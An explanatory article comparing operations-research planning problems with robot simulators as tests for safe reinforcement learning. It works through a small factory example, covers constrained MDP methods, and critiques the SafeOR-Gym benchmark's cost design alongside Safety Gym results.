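# Operations research problems as tests for safe reinforcement learning

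## What safe reinforcement learning and operations research each bring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries an action, usually in a simulator, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that lead to higher total scores. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits. For example, a robot should reach its target quickly without hitting anyone. Operations research (OR), an older discipline, applies mathematical models, solvers and decision rules to planning the use of limited resources, such as machines, trucks and staff.

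Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have mostly tested their algorithms on simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) proposes testing them on operations research problems, where capacities, deadlines and logical rules limit decisions at every step. Much of the disagreement over this proposal comes from how the two fields formulate problems, and a small factory can illustrate both formulations.

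### A factory as a decision problem

The factory has one machine, one warehouse and a list of weekly orders, each with a quantity and a due date. Every Monday the planner decides how many units to make and whether to stop the machine for a week of maintenance. The warehouse ships each order in the week it is due if there is enough stock.

The *state* is everything that matters for Monday's decision: the stock, the open orders with their due dates, and the number of weeks since the last maintenance. The *action* is that decision. The *reward* is the week's revenue minus the factory's spending on production, storage and maintenance. An *episode* is one complete run, say twelve weeks, after which the simulator resets.

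A *policy* is a rule that maps the state to an action. A person could write one by hand, such as "Make whatever falls due next week, and service the machine every sixth week." A policy can also be a neural network that takes in the stock and order figures and outputs a production quantity. Training the network means adjusting its weights to increase the total reward of an episode. A policy may also randomise, for instance by servicing the machine with probability 0.3 whenever five weeks have passed.

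Adding the probabilities with which each state and action lead to the next state gives a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the current state holds all the relevant history. If the planner's records left out the weeks since maintenance, the state would lack a number that affects the risk of a breakdown, and the description would no longer be Markov.

Reward alone does not keep the factory within its limits. If a late delivery loses little money, the most profitable policy delivers late. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second signal, the *cost*, which counts broken limits, such as one point for each late order or each week in which the warehouse overflows. This cost does not include the money the factory spends, which is part of the reward.

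### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with such a cost signal and a budget for it. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, lists the ingredients as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. With a budget $d$, the task is

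$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes an average over random demand, breakdowns and the policy's own random choices. If the cost counts late orders and $d=1$, the factory may have at most one late order per twelve-week run on average, which is a weaker requirement than at most one late order in every run. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and budget.

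An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) recalls. With a budget, the best policy may need to be random, and it may depend on the starting state. Suppose the factory has only two policies. The "rush" policy earns 100 (in thousands of euros) per run and delivers four orders late on average, while the "careful" policy earns 70 and is never late. If the budget allows an average of one late order per run, careful is the only deterministic choice that meets it. A planner who chooses randomly before each run, rushing with probability 1/4, also meets the budget, with an expected cost of exactly 1, and raises the expected reward from 70 to 77.5.

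An optimal policy needs little randomisation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. McMahan still finds randomised policies unattractive in practice, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, whereas a linear program finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time.

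That linear program is worth seeing, because OR solved CMDPs this way long before anybody trained a neural network on one. The unknowns are the frequencies $\zeta(s,a)$ with which the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the version in the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation*, later weeks count for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. Written for a reward to maximise, it reads

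$$\max_{\zeta\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}\zeta(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}\zeta(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)=p(s')\ \text{ for all } s',\qquad \sum_{s,a}\zeta(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d .$$

The equality holds because each visit to a state $s'$ comes either from starting there, with probability $p(s')$, or from a transition into it. The budget adds one more constraint. In state $s$, the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\zeta(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $\zeta$ over all actions in $s$, so it randomises wherever more than one action has positive frequency.

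The main reason to train a policy by trial and error is the size of the problem. If the warehouse can hold 0 to 110 units, up to five weeks can have passed since maintenance, and the order book has five slots, each with one of 20 quantities and one of 12 due dates, there are more than $10^{14}$ states. The program needs a variable for every action in every state, as well as all the transition probabilities $P$. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator to draw samples from.

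### Three ways to train within a budget

The simplest method folds the cost into the reward with a fixed weight $w$ and maximises $J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi)$. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this unchanged, but $w$ is hard to choose. In the two-policy factory, rush scores $100-4w$ and careful scores 70, so they tie at $w=7.5$. Below that weight, training favours rush, and four orders per run go out late. Above it, training favours careful, and the factory gives up the extra 7.5 in reward that the budget would have allowed. At exactly 7.5, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the score doesn't steer training towards the mixture that meets the budget. Nobody knows the tying weight in advance, and it doubles to 15 if all the money amounts double.

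The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It works with the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ plays the part of $w$. Each round runs a batch of episodes, measures the average cost, and moves the multiplier by a step of size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The policy then takes a training step on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the next round begins. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over budget and falls once it is under.

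This can be worked by hand for the factory, with $\eta=0.5$, $\lambda=0$ at the start, and the simplifying assumption that training finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ in every round. Rush is three late orders over budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 1.5 a round until it reaches 7.5, where rush and careful tie and we assume careful is chosen. Careful is one order under budget, so $\lambda$ falls to 7.0, where rush is best again and raises it to 8.5. Careful is then chosen for three rounds (at 8.5, 8.0 and 7.5) until $\lambda$ is back at 7.0, and the cycle of one round of rush and three of careful repeats. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 1, which meets the budget, but the policy in any single round is either rush or careful. Saving the latest policy when training stops therefore gives one of those two, depending on the round.

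Real training changes the policy gradually, so the swings are less abrupt, but they are still a familiar nuisance. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats them as a feedback control problem, regulating the measured cost as a thermostat regulates temperature. Its controller includes the classic multiplier update and a variant built on the standard industrial "PID" controller as special cases, and it reduced the oscillation in simulated tests. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead fits the multiplier by regression, the way one fits a curve to data, and proves that training converges to an optimal policy.

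The choice of optimiser can also affect how a safe reinforcement learning method responds to a violation. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a Lagrangian method built on OmniSafe, an open-source library that many safe reinforcement learning experiments use. The method updates the multiplier with the Adam optimiser before it updates the policy, and clips the multiplier at zero. Adam rescales the gradient, so the first step is the same size however large the violation is. A factory one late order over its budget would therefore get the same initial change in the multiplier as a factory fifty over.

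The third method leaves the reward as it is and restricts each training step. Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the best-known version, CPO. Data from the current policy $\pi$ can predict how a slightly different policy $\pi'$ would do, but the prediction gets worse as the two policies drift apart. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the reason explicit: the estimate matches the true value and its slope at the current policy, and only there. So CPO searches within a small neighbourhood, the trust region, for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the budget. In the discounted setting, and in a form close to the one in *TRC* (2023), each step solves

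$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A_R(s,a)\right]\ \text{ subject to }\ J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right]\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big]\le\delta .$$

The advantage $A_R(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ brings than the policy's average behaviour in state $s$, and $A_C$ is the same for cost. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\delta$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

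Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on how far a single update can exceed the budget, though the bound allows some violation. The update with the strict guarantee takes steps too small to be practical, so the working algorithm solves an approximation that uses linear estimates of reward and cost and a quadratic estimate of the distance between the old and new policies. In practice, CPO approximately satisfies the budget at each step of training, whereas the Lagrangian method may overshoot for many rounds before the multiplier grows large enough to correct it.

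### The same factory as a mixed-integer program

An OR analyst usually starts by writing each limit as an equation or inequality that every acceptable plan must satisfy, and probably would not start with a cost signal.

Shorten the horizon to three weeks, so that the answer is easy to check by hand. The factory starts with 80 units in stock. Orders of 60, 90 and 120 units fall due in weeks 1, 2 and 3; call them $q_1,q_2,q_3$. The machine makes at most 100 units a week, the warehouse holds at most 110 at the end of a week, and the machine needs one week of maintenance before the three weeks are over. Since every order has to go out, revenue is the same under every plan, and the aim is to keep storage low. Let $x_t$ be the units made in week $t$, $I_t$ the stock at the end of it (with $I_0=80$), $y_t$ equal 1 if the machine runs, and $m_t$ equal 1 if it is under maintenance:

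$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & I_1+I_2+I_3\\
\text{subject to}\quad & I_t=I_{t-1}+x_t-q_t\\
& 0\le I_t\le 110\\
& 0\le x_t\le 100\,y_t\\
& y_t+m_t\le 1\\
& m_1+m_2+m_3\ge 1\\
& y_t,\,m_t\in\{0,1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a mixed-integer program because some unknowns are ordinary quantities and others are yes/no choices. Its constraints fall into the groups that Ramanujam and colleagues name when they describe OR problems. The 110 units of storage and the 100 units of weekly output are *capacity* constraints. The due dates and the maintenance deadline are *timing* constraints, and the due dates enter through the rule that stock may not fall below zero after an order leaves. The line $y_t+m_t\le 1$ is a *logical* constraint, which means that the machine cannot run while it is under maintenance. Unlike a capacity constraint, it cannot be violated by a small amount, because the machine is either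 under maintenance or not.

Even a tiny instance is awkward because the constraints interact over time. Suppose the planner puts maintenance off until week 3. Weeks 1 and 2 go well, but the warehouse limit caps the stock at 110 units when week 3 begins, and the order that week is for 120. With the machine down, the factory is ten units short, and the planner can do nothing in week 3 to fix it. Maintenance in week 2 works only if the factory makes 90 units in week 1 and 100 in week 3, which leaves 110, 20 and 0 units in stock at the end of each week, a total of 130. Maintenance in week 1, followed by production of 90 and 100 units, leaves 20, 20 and 0, a total of 40.

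A solver finds that answer by branch and bound. It first drops the yes/no requirement and lets the machine be, say, 0.4 under maintenance. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which is easy to solve, and its optimum is a bound that no real plan can beat. If the relaxed answer contains fractions, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with $m_1=0$ and one with $m_1=1$, and solves the relaxed version of each. It discards any branch whose bound is worse than the best real plan found so far. In the factory, the relaxed minimum is 40 and a real plan achieves 40, so the search can stop without branching. Forbidding maintenance in week 1 would raise the minimum to 130. Larger problems can require many more branches, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with problem size.

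The software finishes with either a plan that satisfies every constraint, up to a tiny numerical tolerance, and a proof that no better plan exists, or a proof that no plan satisfies all the constraints. If the analyst stops it early and it has already found a plan, the difference between that plan's value and the best bound limits how far the plan can fall short of the best possible result, which is called the optimality gap. The three training methods above produce a policy and an estimate of its average cost, but no comparable proof or bound.

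The guarantee applies only to the model, though, in which there are three known orders and the machine never breaks. Ramanujam and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi to compute the true optimum of their deterministic environments, with all constraints enforced. For the one environment with random machine failures, they had to give the solver every failure in advance, so its result is only an upper bound on what any policy could achieve on average. A policy, by contrast, can select an action for whatever state occurs.

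### CMDPs in operations research before machine learning

The CMDP came out of OR. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the linear programs for ordinary MDPs to 1960 papers by D'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne, and the study of MDPs with additional constraints to a chapter in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. His example of a problem where such constraints arise naturally is minimising total inventory costs while keeping the shortage below a given number, which could describe the factory. The Lagrangian method also has a history in OR. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, worked out the approach and a related linear program in an OR journal, and Ramanujam and colleagues cite his monograph on CMDPs for the formalism.

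An early large application of the theory was in Arizona, where Golabi, Kulkarni and Way built a model for choosing maintenance policies for the state's 7,400 miles of highway (*A Statewide Pavement Management System*, 1982). According to *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), the model used a Markov process to describe how pavement wears under traffic and weather and how much each level of spending improves it, and a linear program to find the lowest total spending that would keep the network at specified standards. Golabi and colleagues put the saving in the first year, fiscal 1980–81, at 14 million dollars, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and forecast savings of 101 million over the next four years.

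*Maintenance optimization for transportation systems with demand responsiveness* (Durango-Cohen and Sarutipand, 2009) classes the Arizona model among the constrained MDPs with randomised policies. Such policies are practical on a road network. If the policy resurfaces roads in a given condition with probability 0.3, the department can resurface about 30 per cent of those miles. An average over thousands of miles is also close to what the department will get, which is not true of one machine in one week. The drawback, as Durango-Cohen and Sarutipand point out, is that the model does not identify individual roads. It prescribes the same treatment for two parallel routes in equal condition, and does not prevent the department from digging up both at once. Arizona later moved to different software when it wanted the system to support day-to-day maintenance as well (Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet,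 2006, *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*).

One such system used learning well before the current wave of safe reinforcement learning. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that has chosen collection actions for overdue taxes since December 2009. The state of a case consists of about 200 features of the taxpayer's history, which gives far too many possible states for a linear program over all of them, so the system alternates between two steps. A regression estimates the long-term return of each action for groups of similar taxpayers, and an optimiser then allocates actions across the whole population within the limits on staff. The system treats legal requirements, such as the rule that a warrant must precede a levy, as hard rules that restrict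 the available actions rather than as part of a budget. Collections rose by 83 million dollars, or 8 per cent, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources. They typically grew by 2 to 4 per cent a year before that, so the system probably accounts for somewhat more than half of the rise.

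## The case for testing on planning problems

Arizona's road model and New York's tax system each served a single agency. A researcher with a new safe reinforcement learning algorithm needs a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that anyone can download and run, so that different groups can compare results. In June 2025 Ramanujam and colleagues, seven researchers in chemical engineering at Purdue University and one at ExxonMobil, posted a benchmark made of planning problems. Their 2026 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, covers eight algorithms, up from five.

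### Why planning problems

Planning problems have many limits built in. One example is unit commitment, the task of deciding which generators to run each hour and how much power each should produce. A generator that has just started must stay on for a minimum time, and one that has just stopped must stay off for a minimum time. There are also limits on how fast its output can rise and how fast it can fall. One case study that Ramanujam and colleagues use has five generators and 24 hours. With four limits per generator per hour, 480 violations are possible in a single run.

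The limits also connect decisions made at different times, as they did in the factory that put off its maintenance until week 3. Switching a generator off at midnight saves fuel, but if it can't restart before the morning peak, the grid may run short of power at seven.

Planning problems also mix yes/no choices with choices of quantity, such as whether a generator runs and how much power it produces. These choices depend on each other. If a generator must produce between 40 and 100 megawatts when running, its output can be zero or anything from 40 to 100, but nothing between zero and 40. A robot's joint motor, by comparison, usually accepts any force between two limits.

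Violating constraints in these settings can do real harm. Ramanujam and colleagues give the examples of overloading a network, missing a maintenance schedule and running a process outside its safe limits. If safe reinforcement learning is meant for power grids and chemical plants, it makes sense to test how well it satisfies their constraints.

The most persuasive argument is probably that, on the suite's deterministic problems, the solver's optimum shows how much reward an algorithm has missed. On most simulated robot tasks, nobody knows the highest reward a safe policy could earn, so researchers can only rank algorithms against each other. In the inventory problem, the best of the eight algorithms earned about 7,600 with no violations. Without the solver's plan, which earned 11,266, that result would look like a success.

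Ramanujam and colleagues argue for training a policy instead of relying on a solver because grid operators solve unit commitment again and again as forecasts change, and the mixed-integer program for a real grid can be too large to solve in time. A trained policy needs only one pass through a neural network to respond to a new forecast. That is a good reason to want learned policies for large grids, but the case study has five generators, few enough for a solver to find the optimum. Good results on this benchmark, or on any other that requires known answers, would not show that a policy still works on problems too large for the solver.

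### The nine environments

An *environment* is the simulator that a policy interacts with. The suite has nine environments, covering chemical production, power systems and supply chains. The last column of the table shows where a failure to meet demand appears, which differs between environments.

| Environment | What the policy decides | What the cost charges for | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
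| Resource task network | Batch size of each task in a chemical plant | Stock outside its bounds, tasks on busy equipment, corrections to infeasible batches | Reward |
| State task network | Batch size of each task on each piece of equipment | The same | Reward |
| Unit commitment | Which generators run each hour, and their output | Minimum on and off times, speed of output changes, overloaded lines | Reward |
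| Generation and transmission expansion | Where to build generators, and how much power to send between regions | Too many generators in a region, power shortfalls | Cost |
| Blending | What to buy, how to mix it, how much to sell | Stock outside its bounds, filling and emptying a blender at once, off-specification products | Reward, as lost sales |
| Multi-echelon inventory | How much to order on each route of a supply chain | Orders, stock and backlog outside their bounds | Reward, plus cost if the backlog passes its bound |
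| Grid storage | Generator output, battery charging, deliberate power cuts | Values outside their limits, power that does not balance | Reward |
| Scheduling and maintenance | When to run and service compressors, how much product to buy in | Early, late or interrupted maintenance, production during repairs | Cost |
| Air separation unit | Hourly production of gases for daily deliveries | Stock outside its bounds | Cost |

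Gym, the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, and its successor Gymnasium return one score per step, the reward. Ramanujam and colleagues add a wrapper, under 50 lines of code, that also supplies the cost and presents each environment to the OmniSafe library as a CMDP. OmniSafe defines every environment, including its robot tasks, as a Python class built on a general class named `CMDP`, so the same algorithm can run on a simulated robot or a chemical plant without being rewritten. The data for each instance, such as the number of generators or the demand in each hour, are in separate JSON files, so users can also make larger instances without changing the simulator.

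In these mixed-integer problems, the policy chooses whole numbers only indirectly. In expansion planning, for example, it outputs continuous numbers between −1 and 1, which the environment rescales and rounds. If a region has room for five generators, an output of −0.05 corresponds to 2.375 generators, which rounds to two, and an output of 0.05 corresponds to 2.625, which rounds to three. The algorithm therefore adjusts a continuous number rather than choosing between two and three as separate options. Changing that number has no effect unless it crosses a rounding threshold.

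Reinforcement learning researchers already had operations research problems to work with before this suite. The library or-gym offers classic ones through the standard Gym interface, and SustainGym covers energy systems. According to Ramanujam and colleagues, both mostly handle constraints by cutting values back to their bounds or subtracting penalties from the reward, and neither works with safe reinforcement learning algorithms without modification. The weakness of a penalty, as the two-policy factory showed, is that somebody has to guess the right weight in advance.

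All three suites mix discrete and continuous decisions, so that feature distinguishes SafeOR-Gym from robot benchmarks but not from its predecessors. The comparison lists a cost signal and nonconvex constraints as features of SafeOR-Gym alone. The set of acceptable plans is convex if any weighted average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. In the blending environment, the set is nonconvex because a blender may not fill and empty in the same period. For example, one acceptable plan puts in 10 units and another takes out 10, but their average puts in 5 and takes out 5, which is forbidden. An algorithm that improves its policy by small steps may have to pass through forbidden plans to get from one good plan to another.

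Ramanujam and colleagues say that the problems in SafeOR-Gym are much harder than those in OR-Gym because of their constraints, even though they are smaller on average. The average observation has 86 numbers in SafeOR-Gym and 242 in OR-Gym, and the average action has 32 and 57, although SafeOR-Gym's largest instances are bigger. The claim is plausible, but their comparison does not measure difficulty directly, for instance by running the same algorithm or solver on both suites. They also say that simple rules of thumb typically violate the constraints in their environments, but a simple reorder rule does very well in the inventory environment.

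### Cost or lost reward

Ramanujam and colleagues put a constraint in the cost if it is critical to safety or is a hard physical limit, such as a warehouse being unable to hold a negative amount of stock. Other constraints, such as delivering a product on time, go into the reward as penalties.

If unmet demand is part of the reward, a policy will leave customers short whenever that is cheaper, just as the factory would deliver late. When it is part of the cost instead, the policy has to keep it within the budget.

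In practice, the suite penalizes unmet demand through the reward in some environments and through the cost in others. When generators fail to meet the load in unit commitment, the policy loses reward in proportion to the missing power. When a region runs short of power in expansion planning, the policy incurs a cost equal to a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the square of the shortfall, although both failures leave people without electricity. The two chemical scheduling environments penalize unmet demand in the reward at 1.5 times the product's price, while the two air separation environments count it in the cost.

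Some of this may be deliberate. The air separation plant with the compressors can buy a limited amount of product from outside when its own machines are down, so treating demand as a limit there is reasonable. A power company also plans new generators in order to meet demand. Still, a cost of zero means different things in different environments. In expansion planning it implies that every region had enough power, but in unit commitment there could still have been a blackout.

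### One step in the resource task network

The resource task network is a good environment to examine in detail because it includes most of the suite's design choices. Constantinos Pantelides proposed this type of model in 1994 for plants that process materials in batches. It describes a plant as a set of *resources* and *tasks*, where each task turns some resources into others. Equipment counts as a resource, so a task that needs a reactor takes one out of the available stock when it starts and returns it when it finishes.

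The state has three parts: the stock of every resource, a queue of everything that running tasks will deliver in later periods, and the demand for each product up to the end of the run. The case study has three raw materials, two intermediates, two products and three pieces of equipment, so the stock takes ten numbers. Demand for the two products over 30 periods takes another 60. Leaving out the queue would break the Markov property, because two plants with equal stock could have very different deliveries on the way.

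The action is one number $a_i$ between −1 and 1 for each task $i$. The environment scales it to a batch size between the smallest and largest batch that the equipment can process:

$$\tilde a_i=\frac{a_i+1}{2}\,\big(V_i^{\max}-V_i^{\min}\big)+V_i^{\min}.$$

Suppose a task takes two periods, and each unit of batch uses 2 units of an intermediate to make one unit of product. Batches can range from 10 to 50. If the policy outputs −0.5, the proposed batch is $0.25\times 40+10=20$, which needs 40 units of the intermediate when only 15 are in stock.

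The environment now works out the largest batch that the stock allows,

$$b_i=\min_r\ \frac{\max\big(0,\;X_r-X_r^{\min}\big)}{|\nu_{i,r}|},$$

where $X_r$ is the stock of resource $r$, $X_r^{\min}$ is the lowest permitted stock (zero here), and $\nu_{i,r}$ is the amount that the task uses per unit of batch. The minimum runs over the materials that the task consumes. Here $b_i=15/2=7.5$. Since 7.5 is below the minimum batch of 10, the task cannot run at all, and the environment sets the batch to zero. With 30 units in stock, the limit would have been 15, and the environment would have reduced the proposal from 20 to 15. It also cancels any task whose equipment is busy.

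A tiny difference in stock has a large effect near the minimum batch size. The plant makes a batch of 10 with 20 units of the intermediate, but nothing with 19.9.

After these corrections, the environment removes each task's inputs from stock and places its outputs in the queue. Outputs that are due move from the queue into stock. Finally, the environment resets any stock level outside its bounds to the nearest bound.

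The cost for the step has four terms:

$$C=C^{\text{lb}}+C^{\text{ub}}+C^{\text{eq}}+\lambda_{\text{sanit}}\,C^{\text{sanit}}.$$

$C^{\text{lb}}$ counts the intermediates and products whose stock fell below the lower bound. $C^{\text{ub}}$ counts all resources above their upper bound. $C^{\text{eq}}$ counts cases in which a task ran without the equipment it needed. $C^{\text{sanit}}$ adds up the differences between the batches the policy proposed and those the environment carried out, and $\lambda_{\text{sanit}}$ weights that sum. In the example, no stock left its bounds and no task ran without its equipment, so the first three terms are zero. The environment cut the batch from 20 to 0, so the cost is $20\,\lambda_{\text{sanit}}$.

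The reward is the revenue from sales minus the cost of utilities such as electricity, a penalty for unmet demand, and the cost of any raw materials the plant had to order. Suppose the product sells for 10, the plant has 3 units in stock, and customers ask for 8. The plant earns 30 from selling its 3 units and incurs a penalty of $1.5\times 5\times 10=75$ for the 5 it can't supply. It ran no task, so it paid nothing for utilities, and the reward is −45.

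The plant that had 30 units of the intermediate and ran a batch of 15 gets a worse reward in this period, −60 if utilities cost 1 per unit of batch. Its 15 units of product are still in the queue, and their benefit shows up in the reward only when they arrive. Learning which batches are worthwhile therefore requires connecting a reward with a decision made several periods earlier, and there are more steps between the two when a product is made through two intermediates.

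### When the environment corrects the policy

In the example, the policy proposed an infeasible batch, but the plant never ran it. The environment replaced the batch with zero and recorded the difference as cost. Part of the cost the suite reports therefore measures the size of such repairs, not the number of limits broken.

Ramanujam and colleagues do this on purpose. They penalize the policy for the action it requested, then correct the action so that the simulated plant stays in a feasible state. In unit commitment, if a generator can raise its output by 50 megawatts an hour and the policy requests 80, the environment raises it by 50 and penalizes the policy for the other 30. Some correction of this kind is hard to avoid, because the simulator has to produce a next state and a physically impossible one isn't useful. The environment could instead end the run at the first infeasible request,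 but then the policy might hardly ever see the later periods early in training.

The design does make the cost hard to interpret. In the resource task network, the total adds counts of violations to quantities of material. A cost of 20 could come from 20 stock levels out of bounds or, with $\lambda_{\text{sanit}}=1$, from a single batch that the environment cancelled. A factory manager could make sense of a budget of "at most one late order per run", but not a budget of 20 in these mixed units. Ramanujam and colleagues do plot the violations by type during training, which is more informative than the total.

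The scaling formula printed in the paper also gives a policy no ordinary way to leave a reactor idle when the minimum batch is above zero, because the lowest possible output, −1, corresponds to the minimum batch. The policy has to propose a batch of at least 10 and let the environment cancel it. In our two-period task, the reactor is busy in every second period. Over 30 periods, a policy that runs the reactor without a break would have at least 15 batches cancelled and incur a cost of at least $150\,\lambda_{\text{sanit}}$, despite making no mistake. The solver can leave the reactor idle. If the code follows the printed formula and the case study has positive minimum batches, no policy can reach zero cost in this environment. Four of the eight algorithms finished there with a cost of exactly 71, which would be consistent with a minimum cost above zero but does not establish one.

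The repair also misses some violations, because it checks each task separately. Suppose two tasks share an intermediate with 30 units in stock, each needs 2 units per unit of batch, and the policy proposes a batch of 12 for both. Either task alone could run a batch of up to 15, but together they need 48 units, and the stock falls to −18. Under the printed equations, the environment adds a cost of 1 for the broken bound, resets the stock to zero, and lets both batches go ahead, even though 18 units of the material they use never existed. Correcting the two batches beforehand would have added a cost of $9\,\lambda_{\text{sanit}}$, because cutting 9 units of batch saves 18 units of material. Depending on that weight, the physically impossible outcome may have the lower cost.

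In other parts of the suite, the agent incurs a cost for violations that actually happen in the simulation, as most readers would expect. In the blending environment, an off-specification product goes to the customer, and in expansion planning, a region with too little power stays short.

The blending environment also lets users choose whether it scales infeasible flows down in proportion, sets them to zero, or leaves them unchanged. In the first version of the paper, DDPGLag, which combines the Lagrangian method with learning from stored past experience, received zero reward when the environment scaled its flows down. When the environment left the flows unchanged, its reward was 1,800, the same as the solver's optimum, but its constraint cost was 67,750.

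## The case for testing on robots

A policy in the planning suite can only break rules that somebody has already written into the simulator. Researchers built the standard robot tests because of a different worry, that a program learning by trial and error will try some harmful actions before it can know they are harmful. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite of that name, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm may flail at random and hit somebody nearby. *Safe exploration* is the problem of keeping harm low while the program is still learning.

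Mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody, and in 2019 most reinforcement learning took place in simulators, as it still does. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected this to change. They thought simulators of people and of very complex systems would not be accurate enough, so developers would have to train in the real world. On this view, a useful test puts an algorithm in an environment whose physics and hazards it must learn, and counts the accidents it has while learning.

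There is a second objection to a fixed penalty, besides the difficulty of choosing its weight. Even a weight that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't limit the damage done during training.

### How Safety Gym works

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car must coordinate two wheels to move. Doggo walks on four legs, each with three controls. Every robot has three tasks: move to a goal, press the highlighted button, or push a box to a goal. Each combination of robot and task has three levels of clutter. Level 0 has no hazards and is for debugging, which leaves 18 environments for measuring safety.

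The clutter consists of circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The policy gets a separate simulated lidar reading for each kind of object, so it can distinguish a vase from a goal at a distance. It has to learn during training how the motors move the robot and that touching a vase is bad. The layout changes every episode, so memorising a safe route doesn't help.

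The cost is 1 in any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so a robot can make unsafe contact in 2.5 per cent of steps and still count as safe. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept this budget for the successor suite. Ramanujam and colleagues also use 25 for their planning problems, where it no longer means 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

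Each training run gets three scores: the reward of the final policy, the cost of the final policy, and the cost rate

$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{total cost over the whole of training}}{\text{total number of steps}} .$$

The cost rate measures safety during exploration. If the average training episode meets the budget, $\rho_c$ is at most $25/1000=0.025$. Point and Car train for ten million steps, so a run that only just meets this standard contains 250,000 unsafe steps. That is fine for comparing algorithms, but nobody would let a real machine take that many unsafe steps around people while it learns. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a standard algorithm with no model of the world and no store of past experience has to keep having accidents to learn from them.

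### What the robot tests found

The first results compare constrained algorithms with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. TRPO is another standard algorithm, and the Lagrangian versions add the adjustable penalty. All figures are averages over the 18 environments, given as percentages of PPO's result.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the budget | Cost rate over training |
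|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24 | 2.6 | 24.5 |

Both Lagrangian methods ended close to the budget and took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO during training, but they earned at most a third of its reward. CPO, which is designed to stay within the budget at every update, earned most of PPO's reward but exceeded the budget by more than half as much as PPO did. This result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which Achiam also co-wrote. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors in its updates.

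Doggo was the hardest robot. Without constraints it learned to walk and carry out its tasks, but it earned only 0 per cent of PPO's reward under PPO-Lagrangian and 5.4 per cent under TRPO-Lagrangian. Its low constraint cost isn't much of an achievement, because a robot that hardly attempts its task seldom bumps into anything.

Safety-Gymnasium replaced a physics-simulator interface that was no longer updated. It also added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", more realistic camera images, tasks for several agents and a pair of robot hands. The algorithms still often exceeded the cost budget on its 20 single-robot navigation tasks. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget on 14 of these tasks and CPO on 8. The algorithms did much better on the six velocity tasks, where a robot has to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Every constrained algorithm met the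 budget on average, and PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98 per cent less cost than PPO while earning 45 per cent less reward.

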